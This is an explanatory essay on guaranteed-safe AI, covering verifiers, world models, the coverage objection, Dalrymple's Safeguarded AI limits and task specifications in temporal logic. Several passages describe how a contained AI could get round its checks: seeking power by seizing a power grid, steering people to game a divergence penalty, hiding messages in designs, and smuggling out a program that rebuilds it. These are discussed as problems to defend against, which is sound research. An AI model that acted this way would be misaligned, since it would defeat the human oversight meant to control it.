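# Layered safety specifications for guaranteed-safe AI: general safety limits, task requirements and human approval

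## How a guaranteed-safe AI system is checked, and why critics say the check cannot cover enough

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for making powerful AI systems safe by checking what they produce before it takes effect. The AI may be a large neural network that nobody fully understands. Its output, which could be a plan, a program or a sequence of commands to a machine, is used only after a separate procedure has shown mathematically that it meets a written safety requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named and defined the family.

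Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the limits of testing. People who attack a system can find faults, but if they find none, they may simply have missed them. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of what they were building.

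### Three components and a gatekeeper

Suppose an AI controls the heater on a tank of solvent in a small chemical plant, and the solvent becomes dangerous at 60 °C. Every hour the AI proposes a heating schedule.

To check the schedule, the plant needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world that is separate from the AI. For the tank, a handful of equations relating the heater's setting to the liquid's temperature is enough. The plant also needs a *safety specification*, a mathematical statement of which effects or behaviours are acceptable. Here, the liquid must stay below 60 °C for the whole hour. A *verifier* then proves, or bounds, how far the proposed schedule meets the specification relative to the world model. A *gatekeeper* between the AI and the heater passes the schedule on only if the check succeeds.

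The plant would not need the world model if its safety rules covered only the AI's commands. A verifier can check a rule such as "never set the heater above 7" from the AI's output alone. But the danger comes from the tank's temperature, and predicting the temperature from the commands requires a model of how the tank behaves.

A successful check can yield a *proof certificate*, which is evidence that a simple, trusted program can check regardless of who produced it. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough. So an untrusted AI may search for the proof, even if it also proposed the schedule, and people need to understand only the checker.

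This arrangement answers one common objection. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small neural network, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing tools to analyze. That is a good reason not to attempt proofs about the network's internals, but the gatekeeper checks only the schedule, and a schedule for one heater is small. The objection still applies if someone wants to certify the network once and then let it act without checking each output.

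Each component can be stronger or weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only levels 8 and above as giving strong guarantees. Ad-hoc testing is at level 1, automated searches for bad inputs are in the middle, a sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, and a proof short enough for a person to read is at level 10. World models range from trained black-box simulators to models formally verified against the laws of physics.

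### The definition in symbols

The appendix of the 2024 paper states all this more exactly. Let A be the set of actions open to the AI, S the set of states the world can be in, and O the set of observations the AI can receive. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in the light of past observations and actions; Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. Then:

- A world model is a function m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)). Given a state and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what the AI will observe next and what state the world will be in.
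- A safety specification is a function ψ: Π × M → [0, 1]. It gives each pairing of a policy and a world model a score between 0 and 1.
- A verifier for ψ is an algorithm V: Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1]). It computes or estimates the score, and may return a range instead of a single number.

A guaranteed-safe AI system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ for which V(π, m) lies in some permissible set. For the tank, ψ(π, m) could be the probability that schedule π keeps the liquid under 60 °C, under the least favourable distribution that the world model m allows. If the verifier V returns the range from 0.995 to 1, that probability is at least 99.5%. Whether this is good enough depends on the permissible set, which Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose by collective deliberation.

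The tuple does not include the actual tank, so the verifier's results apply only to π and the world model m. Whether they also hold in the real world depends on a further requirement in the paper's informal definition, that the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. Most of the argument about guaranteed-safe AI concerns this requirement.

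### Bounds that are true without being exact

A cautious world model need not predict the tank's temperature exactly. Suppose the thermometer is crude, so the engineers know only that the liquid starts between 18 and 22 °C, and a given schedule warms it by 20 to 27 degrees, depending on the weather and how full the tank is. Adding the extremes, the liquid ends the hour between 38 and 49 °C, so it will stay below the limit of 60 °C.

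Such a model is *sound*, meaning that everything that follows from it is true of the real system, but it is not *complete*, because some things that are true of the real system do not follow from it. For example, the real tank might peak at 41 °C. The engineers cannot derive that figure from their model, but they do not need it to show that the tank is safe. Their model is a *sound overapproximation*, which allows for everything the real system might do, and possibly more, so whatever a verifier proves safe in the model is safe in reality.

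A cautious model causes some safe schedules to be blocked. If the limit were 45 °C, the verifier could no longer certify the schedule, because the model allows for temperatures up to 49 °C. The gatekeeper would then block the schedule, even though its actual peak is 41 °C. As long as the model's ranges are right, the only errors are harmless schedules being blocked, and no dangerous schedule gets through.

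*Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, extends the idea from quantities to probabilities. When there is no single probability to give, the model uses a set of possible distributions, which is why m returns a set in the definition above. Suppose a worker sometimes opens a hot-water inlet during the hour. The liquid has a 10% chance of reaching 60 °C if the inlet is open and no chance if it is closed. The plant's records show only that the worker opens it between 0 and 2% of the time. The chance of a breach is therefore between 0 and 0.2%, and the verifier has to use the worst figure, 0.2%. That would satisfy a regulator who tolerates one breach in a hundred, but not one who tolerates one in a thousand. If the plant knows nothing about the worker, the inlet could be open anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time, and the best available bound is 10%, however careful the worker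 is.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling people in this way. Nobody has a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to inspect, and they doubt one is possible. The world model can instead include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must confirm that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

The ranges themselves may be wrong, so the paper calculates how much confidence a proof can justify. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets its specification over n steps, then one should believe that it will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for a hundred steps and 37% for a thousand. Because confidence falls as the number of steps grows, the paper proposes deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must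 pass verification again, shut down or move to a safe mode. The guarantee can be no better than the estimate of ε, which somebody has to make, presumably from experience with the tank.

### The coverage objection

Critics' main complaint, the *coverage objection*, is that no feasible set of formal properties rules out all the catastrophes that matter. They seldom dispute the mathematics.

The 2024 definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires a quantitative guarantee, which may be an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, and it allows specifications that tolerate a stated amount of risk. Some critics have taken proponents to promise a failure rate of zero for AI systems in the physical world, and have objected that no engineered system comes with such a promise. That objection does not apply to the 2024 definition, though some proponents did invite the stronger reading.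 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both later co-authored the 2024 paper, gave their 2023 paper on provably safe systems the subtitle "the only path to controllable AGI".

Critics fairly respond that a modest bound gives little protection against an adversary, so for threats of this kind the bound must be very close to zero. If a DNA synthesis machine fails to stop a dangerous pathogen one time in a hundred, an attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding.

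The stronger version of the objection starts from the fact that proofs apply to symbols. Engineers today use formal verification mostly on software. They used it on programs that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which assured them that the software would not fail through its own bugs. The proofs did not cover the descent itself, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. To prove something about outcomes, engineers must first represent the relevant part of the world in symbols, and the AI catastrophes that people fear most involve things that are hard to represent this way, such as living bodies, human minds and whole societies. On this view, the approach works only when little is at stake, and not in the cases where it would be most useful.

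In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds describes a system at four levels: the properties that should always hold, the specification of what the system is meant to do, the implementation that does it, and reality. The gap between each level and the next is hard to close. Hatfield-Dodds says someone who supplies a world model, a specification and a proof has "just moved it around a bit", because they must now show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort directly into asking what could go wrong and why, but still likes formal verification and wants to keep it as one of several approaches.

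Both sides repeatedly discuss DNA synthesis. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. But Dalrymple and colleagues describe two devices. The first is a synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It can compare each order with a list, which is easy to verify, but its protection is only as good as the list. The second is an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies fully to this second device, because it needs a model of how molecular structure leads to disease.

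Critics tend to conflate three claims that can be true or false independently. The claims are that the world model will be wrong, that the safety specification will be incomplete, and that the bounds will be too loose to use.

A world model is wrong when the real system does something that the model does not allow for, such as when the tank's heater sticks and no equation covers a stuck heater. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least requires writing them down where others can dispute them. This seems right, although it defends the approach only by comparison. They also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate and dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker, because an engineer cannot audit a model that exists only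 in a network's weights, and a safety proof must allow for everything that might go wrong, which is more than an AI needs to foresee to make its own plan work. They recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup if observations depart from the model's predictions.

An incomplete specification can defeat the check even when the world model is perfect. The tank's specification has a single clause, on temperature. If a schedule kept the liquid at 55 °C and filled the building with fumes, the verifier would pass it even if the world model predicted the fumes exactly, because no clause forbids them. An AI that searches for plans able to pass the check has no reason to avoid a harm that the specification leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that doing better is hard in open-ended settings. A requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice would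 need a very detailed world model, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. Designers often use a measurable stand-in for harm, but a stand-in that ordinarily tracks harm well may stop doing so once a capable system starts optimising against the stand-in.

Their scale for specifications shows how much a specification can leave out. Hand-written specifications for limited properties are at level 3, comprehensive ones are at level 6, and level 7 is a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. The tank's specification is clearly at level 3, as are most safety specifications that engineers routinely write, such as those requiring a robot to avoid collisions or a drone to stay inside a permitted region.

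In the careless worker example, knowing nothing about one person loosened the bound from 0.2% to 10%. A world model that has to allow for anything a reader might do with a chatbot's answer must also allow for almost any consequence, so the verifier can certify almost nothing. Critics doubt that anyone can build a sound overapproximation of human psychology that still lets the verifier approve useful plans. Some proponents concede this for open conversation but point to electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is better and individual choices matter less. Finding out how loose the bounds are in practice will require building working systems.

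If engineers widen the ranges of values that a world model allows, the model is less likely to be wrong, but the verifier can certify fewer plans. Wider ranges cannot add a clause that is missing from the specification.

Critics also complain that advocates are inconsistent, citing closed and well-understood systems to show that the approach is feasible but general AI and the end of human control to show why it matters. This is a little unfair, since the two arguments often come from different people. But the examples in Dalrymple and colleagues range from translating code between programming languages to an AI that designs interventions in the Earth's climate, with a specification that calls for a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. Engineers could start work on the code translation now, but it is hard to say how a verifier would check that an ecosystem is "healthy".

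### Proofs have become cheap

In 2024 the verifier looked like a bottleneck too. Proving even simple properties of software took long and highly specialised work, and Dalrymple and colleagues could only hope that AI would take over much of it. AI now does much of that work. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, and released it in November 2026. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, which supports the claim that certificates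 are quick to check. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude also proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

A checked proof establishes only the formal statement that someone wrote, which may differ from what they meant. The first of the four criteria that the Lean and Mathlib communities applied was that the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement carefully. Other formalizations are less reliable. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, which an author can easily forget. The same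 post finds that of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on some 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, which nobody known to Xena claims to have checked carefully.

In that last case, Xena remarks, the best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI managed to prove it. This makes sense in mathematics, where a garbled statement will usually be false and so have no proof. The same reasoning doesn't apply to safety specifications, because leaving out a clause makes a specification easier to satisfy. A successful proof is therefore no evidence that the specification is complete.

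Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the main constraint becomes specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They write for a company that works on formal verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence from mathematics supports it. Number theorists agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but there is no comparable agreement on what it means for a plan to harm nobody, and faster provers will not produce one. AI may still help with drafting specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise proposed specifications and to find cases where two candidates conflict.

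Proponents answer the coverage objection by combining several layers of protection instead of relying on a single specification. The layers come from different authors, and no publication describes the full arrangement. A *generic backstop* of a few general limits would apply in every deployment, whatever the task. Each deployment would add a *task specification* from the *principal*, the person or organisation that sets the AI's task. People would have to approve a verified plan before it took effect, and designers would use the scheme only in narrow, valuable domains where good models exist. One layer may catch a failure that another misses, provided that the layers do not all depend on the same mistaken world model.

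## General safety limits meant to hold in every deployment

The 60 °C limit protects one tank of solvent but is irrelevant to an AI that plans a town's water supply. A generic backstop has to apply to both, so its author must describe in general terms what no AI may bring about. David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), the first author of the 2024 paper, has made the fullest attempt. Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) outlines a plan called Safeguarded AI, formerly the Open Agency Architecture, which would keep a very capable AI in a sealed computing environment and let out only plans that pass a formal check. Dalrymple has estimated a roughly 30% chance that the whole plan works in time. The list also includes most of the general limits that proponents still discuss, usually in a line or two.

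### Safety without a theory of the good

Nobody has managed to write down human values in full. Dalrymple proposes that designers instead specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. An AI held to this specification would give people more time to solve the harder problem of building AI that shares their values, though it would not make the world good.

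The plan rests on a conjecture that Dalrymple calls the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means concerning duty and prohibition). *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), a post that collects Dalrymple's statements on the subject, quotes it in full. The hypothesis is that *trajectories*, which are complete histories of the world over a finite period as the world model describes them, have a set of features that people can understand, each measured by a number that is at most zero. One such feature might be minus the number of people a plan kills. Under the hypothesis, if all the features are near zero, one can be reasonably confident that humanity is very likely to survive. The hypothesis also holds that it is feasible to keep them at zero with high probability, using technology already within scientific reach.

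Dalrymple gives the example that someone who understands nothing about music can still protect a listener's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Similarly, Dalrymple hopes for a property that is strong enough to imply that AI does not kill everyone, but much weaker than a specification of everything people would endorse on ideal reflection. There is a wide range of possible properties between those two.

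The range of possible safety limits may not contain a simple one. Hearing loss has one main cause and a well-understood threshold, whereas extinction has many possible causes. Even the weaker limits in the range are hard to express formally. One critic imagines a future in which self-replicating machines have taken the whole world apart, recorded it in detail and used the recordings in an enormous calculation. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on whether the calculation contains people living good lives. A rule that forbids all such futures might exclude some excellent ones, but permitting them all would allow some of the worst.

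A commenter quoted with *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* goes further, denying that any finite set of prohibitions would ensure humanity's survival. The commenter thinks an AI that merely followed such rules could lead people into a dystopia. This objection is stronger against permanent rules than temporary ones. Dalrymple is most optimistic about finding rules that keep people safe for a few weeks, until something better replaces them. Relying on the same rules for decades would be much riskier.

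### Turning "no catastrophe" into a score

To check for the absence of catastrophe, designers have to define everyday terms using things in the world model. Dalrymple concedes that this will take a lot of effort. AI systems of roughly human ability would write formal versions of scientific models, from quantum chemistry to atmospheric dynamics, and of the relations between them, so that a term like "breathable air" can be defined in terms of gases. The approach suits catastrophes that have a physical description, because the laws of physics will stay the same however much AI changes the world, and scientific explanations are short enough for people to audit.

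Dalrymple then restricts the form of the score. It should have a lowest and a highest value, or record only whether a catastrophe occurred, because an AI can always gain by doing more if the score has no ceiling. It should also apply to the whole trajectory, including the AI's actions, and not just to the final state. A heating schedule that takes the solvent to 65 °C and cools it to 40 °C by the end of the hour would pass a check of the final temperature alone. Dalrymple worries more generally that if only final states count, the ends may always justify the means. Scoring the whole trajectory requires the world model to be right about everything that happens along the way, which is more demanding than forecasting the result.

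An AI scored on its probability of success has a reason to seek power, even when the task can only succeed or fail. Suppose one plan for running a town's water supply works with probability 98.4%. Another plan also takes over the regional power grid, so that nobody can switch off the pumps, and works with probability 99.9%. An AI that maximises the probability will choose the takeover. Dalrymple would cap the score at a reasonable level, such as 98%, so that both plans score the same and the AI has no reason to prefer the takeover. The cap doesn't give the AI a reason to avoid the takeover, though, and its search may happen to find that plan first.

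A figure of 98% is sensible for maintaining a water supply but alarming for avoiding a catastrophe. If 35 deployments each carried an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, at least one catastrophe would be slightly more likely than not. Elsewhere Dalrymple mentions a tolerance of one catastrophic event per millennium. So the 98% cap makes most sense for the constructive task, with a separate and much stricter bound on the risk of catastrophe.

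### Penalising change

The safety specification has to count a takeover of the grid against a plan. Dalrymple proposes penalising divergence, so that a plan scores lower the further it moves the world from the course it would have taken if no powerful AI had acted. This requires the world model to describe two histories, one with the plan and one without it.

A simple version of the penalty can reward the AI for controlling people, which it is meant to discourage. Suppose the town has a market, and the world model forecasts that without the AI 600 people will go there on Saturday. If the penalty measures the distance from that forecast, the AI can reduce it by closing roads or sending out advertisements so that exactly 600 people go. Dalrymple recognises this problem and proposes to address it with Knightian uncertainty about human behaviour, which is supposed to make non-interference the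 best policy.

Dalrymple gives the conclusion without a calculation, but one can supply it. Let H be the set of ways in which the townspeople might respond to their circumstances. Let c₀ be their circumstances without the AI and c their circumstances with it. For each possible way of responding h in H, the people do h(c₀) in one history and h(c) in the other. If d measures the distance between the two, the verifier has to assume the worst:

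penalty = max over h in H of d(h(c), h(c₀)).

If the AI leaves the market alone, c equals c₀ and the penalty is zero, whatever the people are like. If it closes a road, then for some h in H hundreds of people will change their plans, and the penalty will be large. The surest way to a good score is therefore to leave people alone. This holds only if the verifier compares the same people with and without the AI. If the verifier compares them with a fixed forecast instead, the AI again has an incentive to manage them.

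Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about the risks of AI, asked in the discussion under Dalrymple's list how anyone would define divergence. Dai pointed out that an AI that achieves anything will set off butterfly effects, and that it was unclear how the rule could permit those and still stop the AI from spreading propaganda. Another reader conceded that they had no direct answer, but suggested that the AI might have no need to spread propaganda, since the plan already assumes worldwide agreement to carry out what the AI proposes. A safety check should not have to depend on such a guess about the AI's motives.

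The market example shows why Dai's question matters. New water pipes change everyone's circumstances a little. If H includes every conceivable response to that change, it includes one in which the whole town riots over the roadworks. Every useful plan then gets the maximum penalty, so the penalty can no longer separate good plans from bad ones. To prevent this, designers must leave implausible responses out of H. But they then need a theory of how people respond, which Knightian uncertainty was meant to make unnecessary.

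After the 2024 paper appeared, Dalrymple suggested a more precise measure. It considers all the futures that might happen without the AI's plan, keeps only those in which the goal is achieved anyway, and calculates how far the plan departs from that distribution. Because it compares probabilities rather than individual histories, it handles butterfly effects fairly well. A plan can change who meets whom at the market without counting as a departure, as long as the probabilities of everything stay the same.

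However, the measure does not account for how much an outcome matters. Under relative entropy, the standard way to compare two sets of probabilities, making certain something that would otherwise have been a coin toss adds 1 bit. A plan that settles three trivial matters of this kind therefore scores 3 bits, more than the roughly 2.3 bits for a plan that raises the chance of a war from 1% to 50%. A critic of the proposal added that people want many things to be very likely that no specification mentions, and that the measure would also penalise a plan for securing them.

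Another commenter would drop the penalty. If designers know which matters the AI should leave alone, they can score each plan as though those matters had turned out as they would have without the AI. The AI then has no incentive to control them, but it also has no incentive to avoid damaging them.

### Measuring harm instead

Most change is harmless, so a more selective limit would count only harm. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI as a research programme, whose goals Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), sets out. One example of a specification there limits how likely harm may be if the AI acts, compared with how likely it would be if the AI did nothing. Ammann offers it as something that the programme's formal languages should be able to express and does not propose it as a rule for all deployments, but it is general enough to be one. It could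 read:

P(harm if the AI carries out the plan) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small number that people choose. Unlike the penalty on divergence, this lets the town have its water without objection. It also makes sense in dangerous situations. If an outbreak is already likely, a fixed ceiling on the probability of an outbreak would block every plan, including those that make it less likely.

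The comparison could also be a ratio of the two probabilities, and the choice matters for rare disasters. Suppose a plan raises the chance of a deadly accident from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The increase is less than 0.01 percentage points and would pass most limits on the difference, but the accident becomes a hundred times as likely.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for measuring the harm a plan would add. Once the AI runs the town's pumps, doing nothing means that the pumps stop. If that would bring a 30% chance of an outbreak, a reckless plan with the same chance of an outbreak counts as adding no harm. When a system is already in charge of something, designers would do better to compare its plans with handing control back to whoever had it before.

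The comparison also fails when two causes compete. Suppose an AI poisons the reservoir an hour before a leaking factory would have. The water ends up poisoned with or without the AI, so the AI appears to have added nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues consider using harm itself as a specification and cite work by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, gives a definition that handles such cases. Roughly, an act harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than both a chosen default and the alternative outcome it is compared with. The definition's notion of causation lets us hold fixed the fact that the factory's poison had not yet arrived. The water would then have been clean without the AI, so the AI caused the harm.

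This definition requires more than the others. The world model must consist of causal equations, so that it can be used to work out what would have happened under different conditions, and someone must specify how good each outcome is for each person and what counts as the default. For example, whether withholding a vaccine harms a child depends on whether the default includes being vaccinated. People disagree about such questions, which the deontic sufficiency hypothesis was supposed to let designers avoid.

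### Plain prohibitions and human boundaries

Proponents suggest some limits that don't mention harm, such as forbidding an AI to copy itself to outside computers, change its own source code, communicate except through approved channels or gather information on certain subjects. A verifier can check a rule about channels largely from the AI's output, like the rule about the heater's setting. Copying is harder to rule out, because a plan may include an innocent-looking program that rebuilds the AI when somebody runs it, so the verifier needs a model of every computer the plan involves. Computers are among the easiest things to model exactly, so making proofs easier to produce should help most here. Ammann points to HACMS, an American defence research programme whose formally verified software held up under sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

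Dalrymple would also limit the complexity of the plans that leave the sealed environment, so that no plan has room for a hidden copy of the AI. This is easy to enforce and quite effective against that danger, since a one-megabyte file cannot hold a one-terabyte network. The limit would not keep out very persuasive text, which can easily fit in a megabyte.

Dalrymple's favourite candidate for the features in the hypothesis is respect for people's boundaries. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* illustrates the idea with a bacterium, which lives only while its membrane holds, and a human mind, which stays sound only if it can keep manipulation out. The mathematical counterpart is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables through which every influence between the inside and the outside must pass. Dalrymple defines piercing a boundary in a comment on that post. The verifier needs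 a detailed physical model and a simplified one in which the world affects a person only through the usual channels, such as the senses. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the simplified model predict worse than a version of it that lets influences cross anywhere. The main attraction of this rule is that it never refers to what people want.

Dalrymple says that sealing an occupied house in concrete would probably violate the occupants' boundaries, because people can normally walk out of their homes. Destroying all of someone's food almost surely would not be a violation. A reader remarks under *Protecting agent boundaries* that blocking out the sun would not be one either, although it could wipe out humanity. Dalrymple accepts the point about food and concludes that the AI also needs a few positive duties to provide clean water and food and keep the atmosphere habitable. A rule that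 protects the skin from knives would also stop surgeons, unless someone adds a formal way for patients to consent. And a clever enemy could hurt a person without crossing any boundary, for instance by creating minds that the person would care about and tormenting them in secret. The concept of boundaries seems to work for violence and pandemics, but much less well for harm that reaches people indirectly.

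### Influence on people's minds

The hardest case for all these limits is "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane", which Dai raised with Dalrymple in the discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems*. AI systems would spread arguments and ideas so effective that people could no longer think clearly. In physical terms, this catastrophe consists of people reading and talking. Dai argued that a limit forbidding it must distinguish arguments that mislead people from arguments that enlighten them, and that this requires either a specification of human values or an account of what makes philosophical reasoning correct, which Dai calls metaphilosophy.

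Dalrymple replied that the sealed AI produces a small controller and a proof that the controller meets the specification. The proof contains only descriptive claims, so the AI never argues about what is good. People debate values earlier, while they draft the specification, with help from AI systems no smarter than humans. The penalty on divergence and the uncertainty about people should steer the search away from plans in which the controller spreads propaganda. Dalrymple granted that someone could deliberately replace the uncertain model of people with a detailed model of how nervous systems respond to language, and treated that as misuse.

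The point about proofs is sound, because flattery and threats have no effect on a proof checker. But the controller could still manipulate people, and nobody has defined the penalty that is supposed to prevent this. The assistants that help with the drafting also talk to people about values, and an AI can be unusually persuasive without being smarter than a human in general.

Boundaries alone do not adequately cover psychological harm, including superhuman persuasion. In Dalrymple's answers under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, ordinary speech leaves a boundary intact, and so does exploiting habits that nobody has corrupted. Only damaging sounds or stimuli far outside normal experience would breach it. Dalrymple is unsure about advertising, because advertisers already do some fairly bad things by ordinary means. He calls this a weak point of the concept and says psychological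 harm needs further criteria. One option is to borrow a formal criterion for deception, but the verifier would then have to treat mental states as beliefs about the world, which is only partly accurate.

A critic of the 2024 paper asked what specification would let their own ideas change radically without letting them be driven insane. Dalrymple did not offer one. He answered that until AI reliably shares human values, very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals that people have agreed on in advance. For example, an AI may make a town's residents more cheerful by cleaning their water, but it may not set out to cheer them up. To enforce this, isolated AI supervisors of roughly human ability could read every proposed action and reject any that they can interpret as a substantive message.

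This is a better answer than the penalty on divergence, because the designers only have to recognise a message rather than say which influences are good. Dalrymple accepts that general-purpose chatbots at that level of ability would have to wait, but argues that the economy can grow enormously without them. His example is a fleet of robots that install solar panels and talk to people only from a highly structured script. But most people use AI through chatbots, and companies could hardly adopt a limit for every deployment if it bans the strongest ones.

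Dalrymple himself points out that the ban could also be evaded. A malicious AI could encode messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design that meets every requirement, and supervisors with human-level ability might not notice. He expected to make this unlikely by training the AI with penalties for needless complexity and for any bias in choosing among equally good designs, and he hoped to fund an experiment on this by the end of 2025. The critic replied that one can manipulate people by leaving things out, which adds no complexity, and that with a method of this kind we know only that nobody has yet found a way it fails. ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and, as Ammann reports, moved the £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models to mathematical tools.

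Despite this gap, a rule about whether an AI may talk to people seems more useful than a rule about how it may do so. An AI that argued openly and deceived nobody might still change many people's minds, and a limit on hidden or damaging influence would not cover this.

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai argues that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades. Dai still doubts that the problem can be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development. If Dai is right, Dalrymple's ban would also have to last for decades, though much of its appeal was that it would be temporary.

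### Which catastrophes the limits would stop

The limits work best against catastrophes that are physical, fast and started by something the AI does. If a plan involves blowing up a dam, seizing weapons or escaping onto other computers, the harm can be described scientifically, happens within the period the verifier examines, and would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. Several limits would therefore catch it. The same is true of a deliberately released pathogen, as long as the world model can recognise one. When biologists cannot tell whether a new molecule is dangerous, designers can still forbid the AI to make new molecules, though this also gives up whatever good those molecules would have done.

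Catastrophes that reach people through their surroundings are harder to catch. Famine, a damaged atmosphere or a collapsing ecosystem breaches no boundary, so designers have to specify each one in advance and set a limit on it. Influence on opinion is harder still to limit, because nobody can say how much is too much. Dai also lists the concentration of power, which the economics of advanced AI may favour. A company or government could gain control of nearly everything through many verified plans, none of which harmed anyone by itself. The penalty on divergence might detect this if it were defined and if the baseline did not shift slightly with every plan.

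The limits do not protect against disasters that the AI fails to prevent. In Dalrymple's account, withholding a cure violates no boundary, because an omission does not change what would have happened anyway. The limits also do not cover harm that occurs after the period under examination. A plan to bury waste in containers that last thirty years would pass any check that looks ten years ahead, and the shutdown timers Dalrymple recommends would stop the AI without preventing the later leak. Dai also mentions harm to AI systems themselves, but writing a limit against it would first require a theory of consciousness.

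General safety limits constrain only the AI systems that run behind a gatekeeper. For all other systems, Dalrymple proposed a political solution in which worldwide limits on computing power would be enforced by monitoring. Ammann now thinks it less likely that countries will agree in time on a gatekeeper for powerful AI, and the programme has turned instead to making society more resilient, starting with secure software.

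## Safety requirements written for one task

A task specification can use facts about a particular deployment, which general limits cannot do because they have to suit every deployment. The engineers at the chemical plant know that their solvent becomes dangerous at 60 °C, so they can forbid heating it to that temperature without first defining harm.

Proponents rely on task-specific requirements when critics doubt that anyone can specify safety. They reply that whoever writes a task specification lists the states the system must not enter in that setting, describes the job separately, and has the verifier check both. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples of what safety might mean for a given task. A self-driving car should obey traffic law and not injure anyone, a program should do its job without security holes, and a drug-discovery AI should propose only molecules whose capacity to cause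 disease is below a set bound.

Engineers can also specify how a whole system must behave when they cannot specify its parts. Nobody can define mathematically which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but engineers can easily state that a self-driving car must not hit one. The world model then becomes harder to build, because it has to account for the camera software missing some pedestrians.

The reply is persuasive for familiar tasks. The engineers can write "60 °C" because chemists have measured the solvent and plant operators have learned from earlier accidents what to watch. But an AI that runs a new kind of factory may create dangers that nobody has listed yet.

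### Naming the danger and the goal separately

A heater that stays off never overheats the tank, but the plant needs the liquid warm enough to pump, say 35 °C. Computer scientists call this kind of task a *reach-avoid problem*, because the system must reach one set of states while avoiding another. The tank's specification could require a probability of at least 99% that the liquid becomes warm enough to pump within sixty minutes and does not reach 60 °C before then.

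One language that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for such requirements is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which engineers use to state how likely events are over time. Let Hot stand for the states in which the liquid is at 60 °C or above, and Ready for those in which it is at least 35 °C but below 60 °C. The requirement becomes:

P≥0.99 [ ¬Hot U≤60 Ready ]

Here ¬ means "not", U means "until", and the number attached to U is the deadline in minutes.

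This formula has a gap. Once the liquid is ready, the "until" imposes nothing further, so a schedule that reaches 35 °C after forty minutes and 65 °C after fifty would pass. The engineers can close the gap by writing two requirements:

P≥0.999 [ G≤60 ¬Hot ] and P≥0.95 [ F≤60 Ready ]

G means "at every moment up to the deadline" and F means "at some moment before the deadline". The engineers can now set a stricter requirement for avoiding the danger than for reaching the goal, since a cold tank only loses them an hour's production.

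A cautious world model makes both the goal and the limit harder to certify. With the crude thermometer, the engineers could predict only that a certain schedule would leave the liquid between 38 and 49 °C, which is good enough for both requirements. But if the pump needed the liquid at 55 °C, the target range would be five degrees wide, and the verifier could not certify any schedule whose predictions spread over eleven. The engineers would have to measure the tank more precisely before the AI could do anything useful.

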